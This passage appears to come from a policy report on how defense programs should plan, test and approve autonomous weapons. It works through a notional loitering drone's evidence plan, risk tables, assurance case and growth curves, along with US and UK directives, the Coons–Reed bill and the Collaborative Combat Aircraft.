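Companies have good reason to resist some of these terms, since their models and training data may be their most valuable property. The government can agree to use them only for testing and not to share them with competitors, as long as independent assessors keep access. It should settle these terms before it signs the contract, while a company that refuses access can still lose the work to a competitor. Afterward, only the winner can supply the data, and it can set the price. The guidebook also notes that contracts may not provide adequate support for continuous testing. To address this, a program could agree in advance on a price for each additional round of tests.

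### Writing the gaps down as risks

Some needs will remain uncertain, and the program should record them as risks. In the Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), a risk statement gives a possible event, its consequence and, if known, its cause. One common format is "if this happens, then that follows". The statement should leave out the response so that people don't describe the risk in terms of the solution they already want.

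The table gives an achievement risk and a demonstration risk for the notional aircraft. It also gives a trigger, an observation after which the program should start its response.

| | Achievement risk | Demonstration risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | In a strong wind, the simple boundary rule turns the aircraft back about 450 meters from the edge, which leaves 83% of the area | Only one suitable range can jam satellite signals, and other programs have priority there |
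| Event | If a more exact rule does not recover enough of the area by the design review | If the range cancels more than a fifth of the booked jamming days |
| Consequence | Then the aircraft cannot both stay inside its area and search 90% of it, and a redesign delays fielding by nine months | Then testers cannot finish 473 jammed searches in time, and the program cannot show that the aircraft stays inside under jamming, even if it does |
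| Likelihood | Level 3 (above 40%, up to 60%) | Level 4 (above 60%, up to 80%) |
| Trigger | Simulated coverage is below 88% two months before the design review | Testers have finished fewer than 200 jammed searches after 26 weeks |
| Response | Fit a camera that can see the outer strip from inside | Reserve time on a second range and use it |

Under the guide, a program scores consequences from 1 to 5 for cost, schedule and performance, and uses the highest score. Failing to meet a key performance parameter scores 5. Being unable to show that the aircraft meets such a parameter should probably also score 5, because the authority may refuse the aircraft just as it would one that fails. A program may be tempted to score this demonstration risk lower because nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

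Under the guide, programs should also consider their risks together. If the two risks in the table have probabilities of 50% and 70% and are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will occur.

The four standard responses to a risk are to accept, avoid, transfer or control it. Transfer works poorly for demonstration risks. A program can make the contractor pay for range time, but if the range has no free days, the evidence will still be missing at the review.

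These scales are meant for events in a program, and they work badly for the behavior of a weapon. The lowest likelihood level, "not likely", runs from just above 1% to 20%. An aircraft that left its area in 15% of searches would fall in that level, even though its breach rate would be 15 times the limit. The sample consequence criteria also have no column for harm to people, so a strike on a school would appear only as poor performance, a delay or a cost. The program should therefore keep the hazards it found through STPA in a separate list with their own limits.

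### An outside look at the risks

The people who list a program's risks usually want the program to continue. Since October 2017, Congress has required an independent technical risk assessment of major defense acquisition programs before milestone and production decisions, according to DAU's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment (ITRA)*. The Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Execution Guidance* (2020) requires assessors to have no obligation to the program or conflict of interest, and to be outside the chain of command between the program and the official who makes the decision. Assessors should start planning 12 to 14 months ahead and finish in time for approval at least 30 days before the decision. A preliminary report gives the program manager a chance to correct factual errors and start fixing problems.

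If the notional aircraft's production decision fell in the same month as its fielding review, the assessors would start planning three to five months into the scored flights. They would receive the final test report only about a month before their own report needed approval, so the program should give them data throughout the flights.

Assessors are expected to use the Department of Defense's *Defense Technical Risk Assessment Methodology (DTRAM)* (2023), a set of criteria covering eight areas, such as software and manufacturing. Within each area, the criteria are grouped under seven factors, such as schedule and resources. None of them mentions autonomy, so a team could work through the whole set without asking whether anyone can stop the aircraft in time. But many of the criteria are broad enough to apply to autonomy if the assessors interpret them that way:

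- The criteria call for measurable requirements. For the aircraft, assessors should ask whether the requirement defines a breach and limits breaches separately under jamming.
- Test ranges have to be available and sufficient. Here that means a range that can jam satellite signals on enough days.
- Security testing has to include adversarial activities. Assessors should ask for decoys and false satellite signals as well as attempts to break into the computers.
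- Rights to data and software have to be sufficient. The assessors can check this by asking the program to run the latest recognizer on a government computer that day.
- Reliability has to follow its planned growth. For an autonomous system, a wrong decision should count as a failure even when every part works.

Under the guidance, assessors should not send the methodology out as a questionnaire. This is wise because a contractor could truthfully answer that a range is available when the range has only ten free days. Assessors should also generally treat missing documents and weak processes as factors in a risk, not as the main risk. That makes sense for a late report, but missing test logs may be the entire demonstration risk, in which case assessors should say so prominently.

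The statutory requirement applies only to major programs, and many drone programs may be too small to count as major. The methodology covers programs of any kind, so a smaller program can ask an outside team to use it.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case connects the evidence to the claim it is meant to support. In the common form the Department of Defense describes, the authors divide a main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with specific evidence, and explain why that evidence is enough. A small case for the notional aircraft might look like this.

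**Main claim:** In the stated conditions, the aircraft leaves its authorized area in at most 1% of searches.

- **The aircraft's position estimate is accurate enough.** Testers compare the estimated error with the actual error, with satellite navigation working and jammed.
- **The monitor starts the turn early enough.** Engineers prove the switching rule correct, measure its response time on the real computer, and fly 3,000 forced approaches to the boundary.
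- **No other software can block or override the monitor.** Engineers inspect the shared power and data connections, then overload the main computer and check that the monitor still works.
- **The aircraft can complete the turn.** Test pilots measure the turn at full weight and in the strongest permitted wind.

**Argument:** If all four are true, the aircraft turns back before it crosses the boundary. The 946 searches check the main claim directly.

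Any of these parts can give reason to doubt the main claim. An enemy who slowly shifts the satellite signal can make the position estimate wrong without jamming the signal. A hot computer can take 3 seconds to respond instead of half a second. The guidebook calls such challenges "defeaters" and recommends recording each one in the case with an answer. For the hot computer, the answer might be a test in a heated chamber. If the program has no answer to the shifted signal, it has to restrict the main claim to places where it does not expect false signals, which reduces the aircraft's value in a war.

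The argument itself can also be wrong. None of the four claims covers an operator who enters the wrong coordinates. "Authorized area" could mean the area entered in the computer or the area the commander approved. If it means the second, the case needs another claim about how accurately people enter boundaries.

Small doubts about the supporting claims add up. If reviewers think each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. Depending on how the doubts are related, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The main claim could still be true if one of the four were false, because the search software usually turns the aircraft without the monitor. The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to calculate, and I would not rely heavily on a single number for the whole case.

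A more serious objection is that an assurance case invites one-sided argument. The people who write it know the conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they look for evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. They might include the 3,000 successful turns but leave out a simulated crossing at a corner because someone thought the wind settings were wrong. A long, orderly document can then give reviewers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

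Supporters can reply that officials rely on an argument whether or not anyone writes it down, and that outsiders can examine it only if it is written. The list of defeaters also gives critics a place to record their doubts. This is a good reply if someone other than the authors looks for the doubts, because authors left to themselves may list only the objections they can already answer.

A program can reduce the problem by paying a second team to argue that the aircraft will leave its area. That team needs all the raw results and a list of planned tests dated before the tests took place, so it can spot any missing results. Assurance cases are already expensive to write and maintain, so a second team may be worth paying for only for a few claims, such as those about boundaries and weapon release.

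### The British directive on dependable AI

The United Kingdom organizes its rules around AI instead of autonomous weapons. The main document is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the publication requires the ministry's AI to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also gives guidance on safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

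*Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the British policy covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones. The policy would therefore cover AI software that sorts intelligence photographs, which the US directive on autonomous weapons does not. The directive does cover autonomous weapons that run on simple hand-written rules, which the British might not consider AI. The notional aircraft has a learned recognizer and chooses its own targets, so the policy and the directive would both cover it.

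US officials examine an autonomous weapon at two senior reviews. In Britain, each major defense organization has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal. A permanent officer may notice problems between reviews, but one person overseeing every AI project in an organization probably can't study the flight data from each.

A British program would still have to do most of the planning described here, because "reliability" needs a measure, a threshold and a test, just as "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. According to *Supporting Resources*, a list of documents for a military ethics project, the second part of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not generally available to the public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which Burges Salmon considers an important guide to the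 evidence the ministry expects. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying the directive.

### Measuring progress before the final test

A program that first measures its breach rate during the scored flights may learn too late that the aircraft is nowhere near the limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends performance growth curves, which show how failures, losses of control or wrong decisions change as engineers correct faults. A common model is

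N = k × n^b

where N is the total number of breaches after n searches, and engineers estimate k and b from the data. If b is less than 1, breaches are becoming rarer. The current breach rate is the slope of the curve, b × N / n.

Suppose the notional aircraft has 10 breaches in its first 50 development searches and 20 in its first 200. Four times as many searches have produced twice as many breaches, so b is 0.5. The current rate is 0.5 × 20 / 200, or 5%, which is half the average so far. On this curve, the rate would reach 1% after 5,000 searches, or 2,500 flying hours. If the program can run only 300 more searches, the rate will still be about 3.2% when development ends. Correcting faults at the present pace would then take too long, and the program would need a different design.

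The forecast is very uncertain. The aircraft would need about 1,400 searches to reach 1% if the total after 200 searches had been 17, and about 25,000 if the total had been 23. But all three figures are far above the 500 searches the program can afford, so the manager can still act on the forecast.

The guidebook warns that most such models ignore changes in the environment. If testers move from a windy coast to a calm desert, the curve will improve even if the aircraft does not. Retraining a recognizer can also make it worse in some conditions, and a smooth curve will not show this. Testers should therefore plot each important condition separately and regularly repeat a fixed set of searches. Even a curve that reaches 1% is only a forecast, so the program still has to fly the scored searches.

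### Approving one task at a time

Armed forces qualify people for new tasks as their training progresses. Under what the guidebook calls task-based certification, they would do the same with autonomous systems, approving each system only for the tasks it has shown it can do.

The notional aircraft could enter service without weapons and only report the radars it finds. This unarmed version would probably not need a senior review. The program could later seek approval for attacks over open desert, and then for attacks near towns. Twenty unarmed aircraft each flying four searches a week would complete 80, compared with 18 on the test range. These searches would provide evidence for the armed version, though less reliable evidence than searches on the range.

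Approving tasks separately can leave gaps between them. An aircraft may search well and fly home well but make mistakes when a lost link forces it to switch from searching to returning, so testers have to include these transitions. The unit also needs a safeguard against using the aircraft for unapproved tasks. For example, the planning software could reject any area that contains a town.

Each wider approval takes work, and for an armed version it may mean repeating both senior reviews. According to the guidebook, judging how well a system does a complex task can also be subjective. Task-by-task approval suits a system whose early tasks are useful in themselves, but it would do little for a missile with only one task.

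### Fallback decisions

Before the scored flights begin, the program should decide what it will do if the results fall short. If it waits for the results, people who have spent years on the aircraft will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence they have. The methodology for technical risk assessments likewise calls for objective criteria, tied to dates, for deciding whether to continue with a technology or drop it.

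A program that falls back on narrower limits needs separate evidence for them. Suppose the 473 jammed searches cover ten kinds of terrain about equally, and the aircraft has breaches over towns but none over open desert. The program might then ask for approval in the desert only. Its 47 or so desert searches would show, with 95% confidence, only that the breach rate there is below about 6%. If the program had planned desert use as its fallback, testers could have flown 299 searches there first.

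Commanders could instead draw the area 1 kilometer inside the real limit. The same test flights can provide evidence for this fallback, because the range's tracking equipment records how far each breach goes. If no breach in 473 searches goes further than 1 kilometer, the program can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of searches would cross the real limit in those conditions. The margin would shrink a 10 by 10 kilometer search area to 8 by 8, or 64% of its original size.

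The program could also increase supervision by having an operator watch one aircraft instead of two, or approve each attack, but testers have to try this arrangement with operators before the program relies on it. Another option is to remove the autonomous mode and have operators choose every target. That would also exempt the aircraft from senior review, provided that the mode is removed, not just switched off.

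A delay helps only if the program can use the time. Six more months without range access would produce almost no flight evidence, so the program should reserve some range time after the last planned flight.

Cancellation is the hardest fallback to carry out, because by then the program has spent most of its money and its staff may lose their jobs. The decision authority should therefore set the cancellation criterion early. For example, it could decide to cancel the aircraft if the development breach rate is still above 3% after 500 searches and engineers have no design change they expect to halve the rate.

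The table sets out the plan for the notional aircraft, again with illustrative figures.

| Attribute | Evidence | Date needed | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside its area | 473 searches with satellite navigation working and 473 with it jammed | 4 months before the review | A breach in at most 1% of searches in each condition, at 95% confidence | Draw the area 1 kilometer inside the real limit |
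| Searches enough of the area | The same 946 searches | 4 months before | At least 90% of the area | Accept 80% and send a second aircraft to search the rest |
| Recognizes protected emblems | Pictures that the developers have never seen, then flights past real emblems | 6 months before | Recognition on at least 95% of passes, false reports on at most 2% | Remove the autonomous mode and have operators choose every target |
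| Lets the operator stop an attack | At least 59 operators, who do not know when a reason to stop will appear | 8 months before | Weapons lock within 10 seconds in at least 95% of attempts, at 95% confidence | Give each operator one aircraft, after testing this with other operators |
| Locks its weapons after losing its link | 299 cut or interrupted links at unpredictable moments | 12 months before | Late or missing locks in at most 1% of cases, at 95% confidence | Delay fielding until engineers fix the fault and testers repeat the trials |

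## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Few programs will reach a review with every attribute fully demonstrated. Suppose testers have flown the notional aircraft on all 473 searches with satellite navigation working and seen one breach, a result that meets the requirement. But the range canceled most of the jamming days, so they have flown only 150 searches with navigation jammed, all without a breach. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the aircraft breaches its limits in fewer than about 2% of jammed searches, and the requirement allows 1%. The aircraft may well meet the requirement, but the decision authority has to decide without knowing whether it does.

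### Five choices

| Choice | What it does to the risk | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Multiplies any fault by the size of the fleet | Civilians and friendly forces near the search area, and the commanders who use the aircraft |
| Approve with limits | Reduces the number of searches, or keeps the aircraft out of untested conditions | The same people, plus units that need the aircraft outside the limits |
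| Buy a few for further testing | Keeps the aircraft out of combat while testers collect evidence | Test crews, and taxpayers if the aircraft need rebuilding |
| Delay | Prevents breaches for now | Troops who go without the aircraft, and the people they would have protected |
| Waive the review | Leaves the aircraft as it is and removes a check that might have caught a fault | The same people as under approval |

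If 100 aircraft each fly four jammed searches a week, a breach rate of 1.5% means six breaches a week, while a rate of 0.1% means one every two or three weeks. The 150 searches without a breach can't rule out either rate.

Limits on the number of searches or on the conditions of use can reduce this harm. A cap of ten aircraft for three months would allow about 520 searches instead of 5,200, so at a breach rate of 1.5% the authority should expect about eight breaches instead of 78. But each search would be as risky as before. A limit on conditions can make each search safer, provided the armed force can enforce it. The force can't enforce an order to use the aircraft only where nobody jams satellite signals, because the enemy can start jamming at any time. It would be better to have the aircraft lock its weapons as soon as it loses satellite navigation. It could still stray over the boundary,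 but it couldn't attack anything there. However, any enemy with a jammer could then disarm it.

The authority can also set an end date for the approval. In his September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, Hegseth tells officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov. An end date is useful only if the authority would withdraw the system. The aircraft will be harder to withdraw after a year, once units have trained with it and commanders have planned around it, so the approval should state from the start which evidence, if still missing, would end it.

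Limited approval also depends on someone monitoring the system in service. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 survey, six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. For those three projects, a conditional approval could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

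Buying a small number of aircraft helps if a shortage of aircraft is holding up the tests. The program still needs 323 searches under jamming, which would take two aircraft about 18 weeks. Eight aircraft could finish in less than five weeks if the range had enough jamming days, but in this case the range caused the delay. A small purchase also limits the cost of a mistake. A $500,000 repair to each aircraft would cost $5 million for ten aircraft and $50 million for 100. But if a commander borrows the test aircraft for a real mission, they have been fielded before the tests are finished.

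### When a delay is worth it

Suppose a delay of T months would let testers find out for certain whether the aircraft is sound. Let p be the chance that it is unsound, B the harm that a sound aircraft would prevent each month, and H the net harm that an unsound one would do each month. If the authority approves an unsound aircraft now, it stays in service for D months before anyone discovers the fault. Approving now is better than waiting if

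(1 − p) × B × T > p × H × D

If the aircraft has a 20% chance of being unsound, the delay is four months and the fault would take a year to discover, the left side is 3.2B and the right side is 2.4H. The authority should approve now only if B is more than 75% of H. If good monitoring would reveal the fault in two months, the right side falls to 0.4H and the threshold to 12.5%. Good monitoring therefore makes early approval much easier to justify, and a program that doesn't know whether it will have monitoring has a weak case for early approval.

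These inputs are guesses, and the answer also depends on how the official weighs different people's losses against each other. B mainly covers the armed force's own troops and the people they defend, while H may fall mostly on civilians in another country, who have no representative at the review. An official who gives those civilians' deaths half the weight of deaths on their own side will accept twice as many of them, for the same benefit, as an official who weighs all deaths equally.

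### The waiver for urgent military need

A program can't directly ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive its senior reviews. Under the Department of Defense directive, the request has to come from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or one of three under secretaries. These officials would otherwise carry out the reviews.

The waiver covers the two approvals and the points that officials verify before giving them. The program must still do the testing, legal review and operator training that the directive separately requires, but without the panel that would have checked whether this work was good enough.

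The directive doesn't define "urgent", set an end date for a waiver, or require the department to disclose one. A waiver granted for a three-month crisis could therefore still cover the weapon three years later. In its 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a significant loophole and asks the department to limit its use. The criticism is fair about the missing end date, but the waiver is hardly an easy way around the rules, since the department's second-ranking official must sign it. An automatic expiry after, say, six months would keep the waiver available for real emergencies and require officials to justify any extension.

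### What is known about the use of the senior review

In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. Three years later, no organization in the department had tried to get a weapon through it, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, also confirmed that nobody had triggered the full review.

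After that, department officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. So the public record suggests that no weapon went through the review in its first ten years, but it doesn't show what has happened since.

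The absence of applicants is weak evidence that the review is rigorous, although CSIS treats it as perhaps the strongest, because programs may have had other reasons not to apply. Many were probably building weapons that the exemptions covered, and others may have misunderstood the policy. CSIS quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed that a person had to authorize every engagement, although the directive expressly exempted the kind of defense he was working on. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defense official still described the directive in much the same way in 2026. This mistake can discourage engineers from building a permitted defense, and can reassure the public about a safeguard that doesn't exist.

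Because of the secrecy, critics can't show that the panel approves weapons too easily, and officials who want faster fielding can't point to a public case in which it delayed a good one.

### The case for speed

Those who want faster approval point to what adversaries are doing. The White House argues in its June 2026 memorandum that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. According to NDTV, the military's revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". On this view, a unit that waits for perfect evidence may lose to one that didn't. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has compared cheap drones to the longbow,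 the "new technology" with which the English beat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. The example is odd because English archers had been using the longbow in major battles for more than a century by then.

Delay does harm, but testing isn't its only cause. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement of the counter-drone memorandum, lists four barriers: permission to connect to networks, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The remedies are mostly administrative. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information. A program that saves three months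 this way loses almost no evidence, so this is the best case for speed, and people who care about evidence have little reason to oppose it.

They also argue that real use produces evidence that test ranges can't. A range has no real enemy, and its mix of conditions is partly a guess. A few months in a war would show how the aircraft performs against jammers and decoys that the testers never thought of.

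But somebody has to find out what the aircraft hit. Suppose it made 400 attacks in a war, and analysts could confirm the target in 240 of them, of which three (1.25%) were mistakes. The other 160 attacks were in places that analysts couldn't observe well, and the aircraft may have had the same difficulty there. If it was wrong in 20% of those, it made 35 mistakes in total, or almost 9%. Combat use also tests the weapon on people who never agreed to take part, and although it helps to discover new kinds of failure, it is a poor way to measure how often they occur.

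Finally, uncrewed systems put fewer of a military's own people at risk. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that test safety rules take account of this, because losing an uncrewed aircraft in a test costs money but doesn't kill a pilot. Testers could then reasonably fly closer to the aircraft's limits and learn faster. This argument supports bolder tests over an empty range, but it does little to support early fielding, because removing the pilot doesn't protect the people on the ground whom a wrong attack would endanger. Removing the pilot may even make officials less careful, since a bad decision would kill fewer of their own crews.

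### The case for holding to the evidence

Those who favor caution also have a military argument. In a June 2026 letter about the planned update of the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US service members. He warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict US access, bases or overflight. An enemy might therefore provoke one by manipulating systems that the United States had fielded in haste. This is more likely if an enemy can easily find a weakness. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in future, but said that people first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

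In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, which shows that a weapon can enter service with a serious weakness. The shootdowns don't show that more testing would have found the weakness beforehand, and no number of tests against ballistic missiles would have found it.

Human Rights Watch worries that the 2023 directive also narrowed what counts as a failure. The 2012 edition defined an unintended engagement by the damage that force caused, while the new one refers to force "against" unintended people or objects. The group concludes that the policy may no longer cover damage to civilian infrastructure that then harms civilians. That conclusion seems too strong, because the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage. But a tester who counted only strikes on the wrong targets, and ignored damage to an apartment block next to the intended target, would make the error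 the group fears.

Deadlines can also pressure reviewers to accept weak tests. A program manager who is six months late will ask whether 150 searches are enough, and nobody will ask for more than 473. Each concession can look small, but together they can triple the limit, which no one would have proposed openly. If reviewers accept 150 searches instead of 299, and next time accept 100 instead of 150, the breach rate that the evidence can rule out rises from 1% to 2% and then to 3%.

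Delay can also save money, because faults generally cost more to fix later. CNAS uses this to argue for involving operators and extra oversight early in development. The argument is strong for hardware, because if an aircraft turns out to need another camera, workers have to open up every one already built. It is weaker for software, because one corrected version can go to the whole fleet, and most of the cost is in testing it again. The argument also doesn't justify every delay before fielding, because faults are cheapest to fix when the program tests early. A program that skips early tests and then asks for six more months has already lost much of the saving.

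### Changes in oversight since 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support, citing redundant work in the office. The services still run their own operational tests, but the office now has far fewer people to check that work from outside the service that wants the weapon. This makes it more likely that nobody independent will notice if tests become worse, though it doesn't prove that they have.

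The group that teaches programs how to follow the department's principles for responsible AI is also understaffed. It had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, and the department is unlikely to fill the rest, according to the Government Accountability Office report that KJZZ describes.

Meanwhile, the department has reorganized how it buys weapons. In November 2025 Hegseth announced an acquisition system built around speed of delivery, in which a single executive manages each portfolio of related programs. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he later ordered the creation of a direct reporting portfolio manager for drones and counter-drone systems. In September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memorandum sets deadlines of December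 31 for talks with Congress about the command's power to buy equipment and October 1, 2027, for the start of operations. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to Vincent.

A command that both buys and uses its weapons would bear the consequences of delay and much of the consequences of failure, which a program office doesn't. That could improve its decisions. But it would still bear little of the harm to civilians, and it would be judging evidence about weapons it had chosen itself. The case for an independent test office therefore gets stronger when the same organization buys and uses the weapons.

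The directive is also due to change. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it passed on September 3, 2026. In July, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. There is no clear sign that the department has published a new edition, so the 2023 text remains the safest basis for planning until a program can confirm that it has been replaced. The department must also now review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has not previously had a fixed revision cycle. If a weapon takes five years to develop, the rules might change several times during that period, so its evidence plan should record which edition each requirement came from.

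The White House told the department to hurry, but its memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and orders standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. Officials have to submit those methods for review before publication "where appropriate", so the public may not see all of them. A standard method could speed up approvals more safely than a waiver, because programs and reviewers would not have to argue about each test from the beginning.

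### The Coons–Reed bill

The directive is department policy, so a later secretary can change it. Senators Coons and Reed proposed putting much of it into law in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The table compares the directive with the bill as introduced (Coons and Reed, 2026).

| | 2023 directive | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
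| Reviewers before fielding | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who consults the Vice Chairman |
| How long an approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What officials can waive | Both senior reviews | Only the updated legal review before fielding |
| Annual report to Congress | Not in the directive | Until 2037 |

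The narrower waiver and the annual report would address two of Human Rights Watch's complaints. But the waiver clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. It lets officials waive the legal review temporarily "for longer than one year", but the senators presumably meant no longer than one year.

Fewer officials would have to agree, because the Under Secretary for Policy, who now has to approve each weapon at both reviews, would have no formal part in either. The remaining under secretary is responsible for both developing new technology and judging it. Reviewing prototypes would catch bad designs earlier, but it could also slow the cheap experiments that show whether a design is bad.

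The three-year limit would force reviewers to re-examine weapons that have changed gradually, but the bill leaves a gap by also treating a "substantially similar" variant as verified. Suppose a program retrains its recognizer every month, and each update changes how it labels 1% of objects. No single update looks important, but after 36 updates, about 30% of objects have a different label if the changes are independent and none reverses an earlier one. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one they approved, not with last month's. This comparison would work well with CSIS's 2022 proposal that the senior review approve a program's procedures for retraining and testing, and list in advance the new features that would require another review.

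The bill also divides autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but defines the levels by how dangerous a failure would be. It doesn't specify what the operator of a dangerous weapon must be able to do, so a program would still have to work that out.

One of the exceptions would cover weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense would have to find, after a review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous supervision, and then notify the congressional defense committees. Any of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The comparison is sensible in principle but would be expensive. If the supervised weapon makes a serious mistake in 2% of missions and the unsupervised one in 1%, the program would need about 1,800 missions with each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference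 at 95% confidence.

The bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems of any size covered by the bill work in realistic conditions. Even if only half of the department's 300 or more AI projects were covered, the office's 46 people would have more than three each, on top of the ships, aircraft and missiles it already oversees. The duty would not apply to exempt weapons, including supervised defenses against missile attacks, although the directive's testing rules do cover them.

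The bill has no force unless Congress passes it, by itself or as part of another law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would give the test office a similar duty. Neither would have much effect without funding for staff.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first two designs, which both flew in 2025. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026. It buys the aircraft separately from the mission software, which would carry out tasks with the crewed fighters. In February 2026 it announced that it was putting software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on the two designs.

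A production decision on that timetable could draw on evidence that the aircraft can take off, follow a route and land. There would be much less evidence about the mission software, which began flying later and performs harder tasks. The decision would not require evidence that the aircraft can safely choose its own targets, as long as a person chooses them. Under the directive, the aircraft would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the Air Force later added a mode in which the aircraft chose targets, the aircraft would need both reviews, unless another exemption applied.

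Deferring the harder autonomy is reasonable if software alone can add it later. The Air Force can then buy aircraft whose flying it has tested, use them for simple tasks, and approve new behavior as it gathers evidence. But the production decision also fixes the sensors, the onboard computer, and the connections that testers need to record the software's internal decisions. If a new behavior turns out to need a better camera, the Air Force will have to modify every aircraft it has bought or give up that behavior. Before approving production, the decision authority should therefore ask for evidence that the hardware can support the deferred autonomy, even if it is years away.
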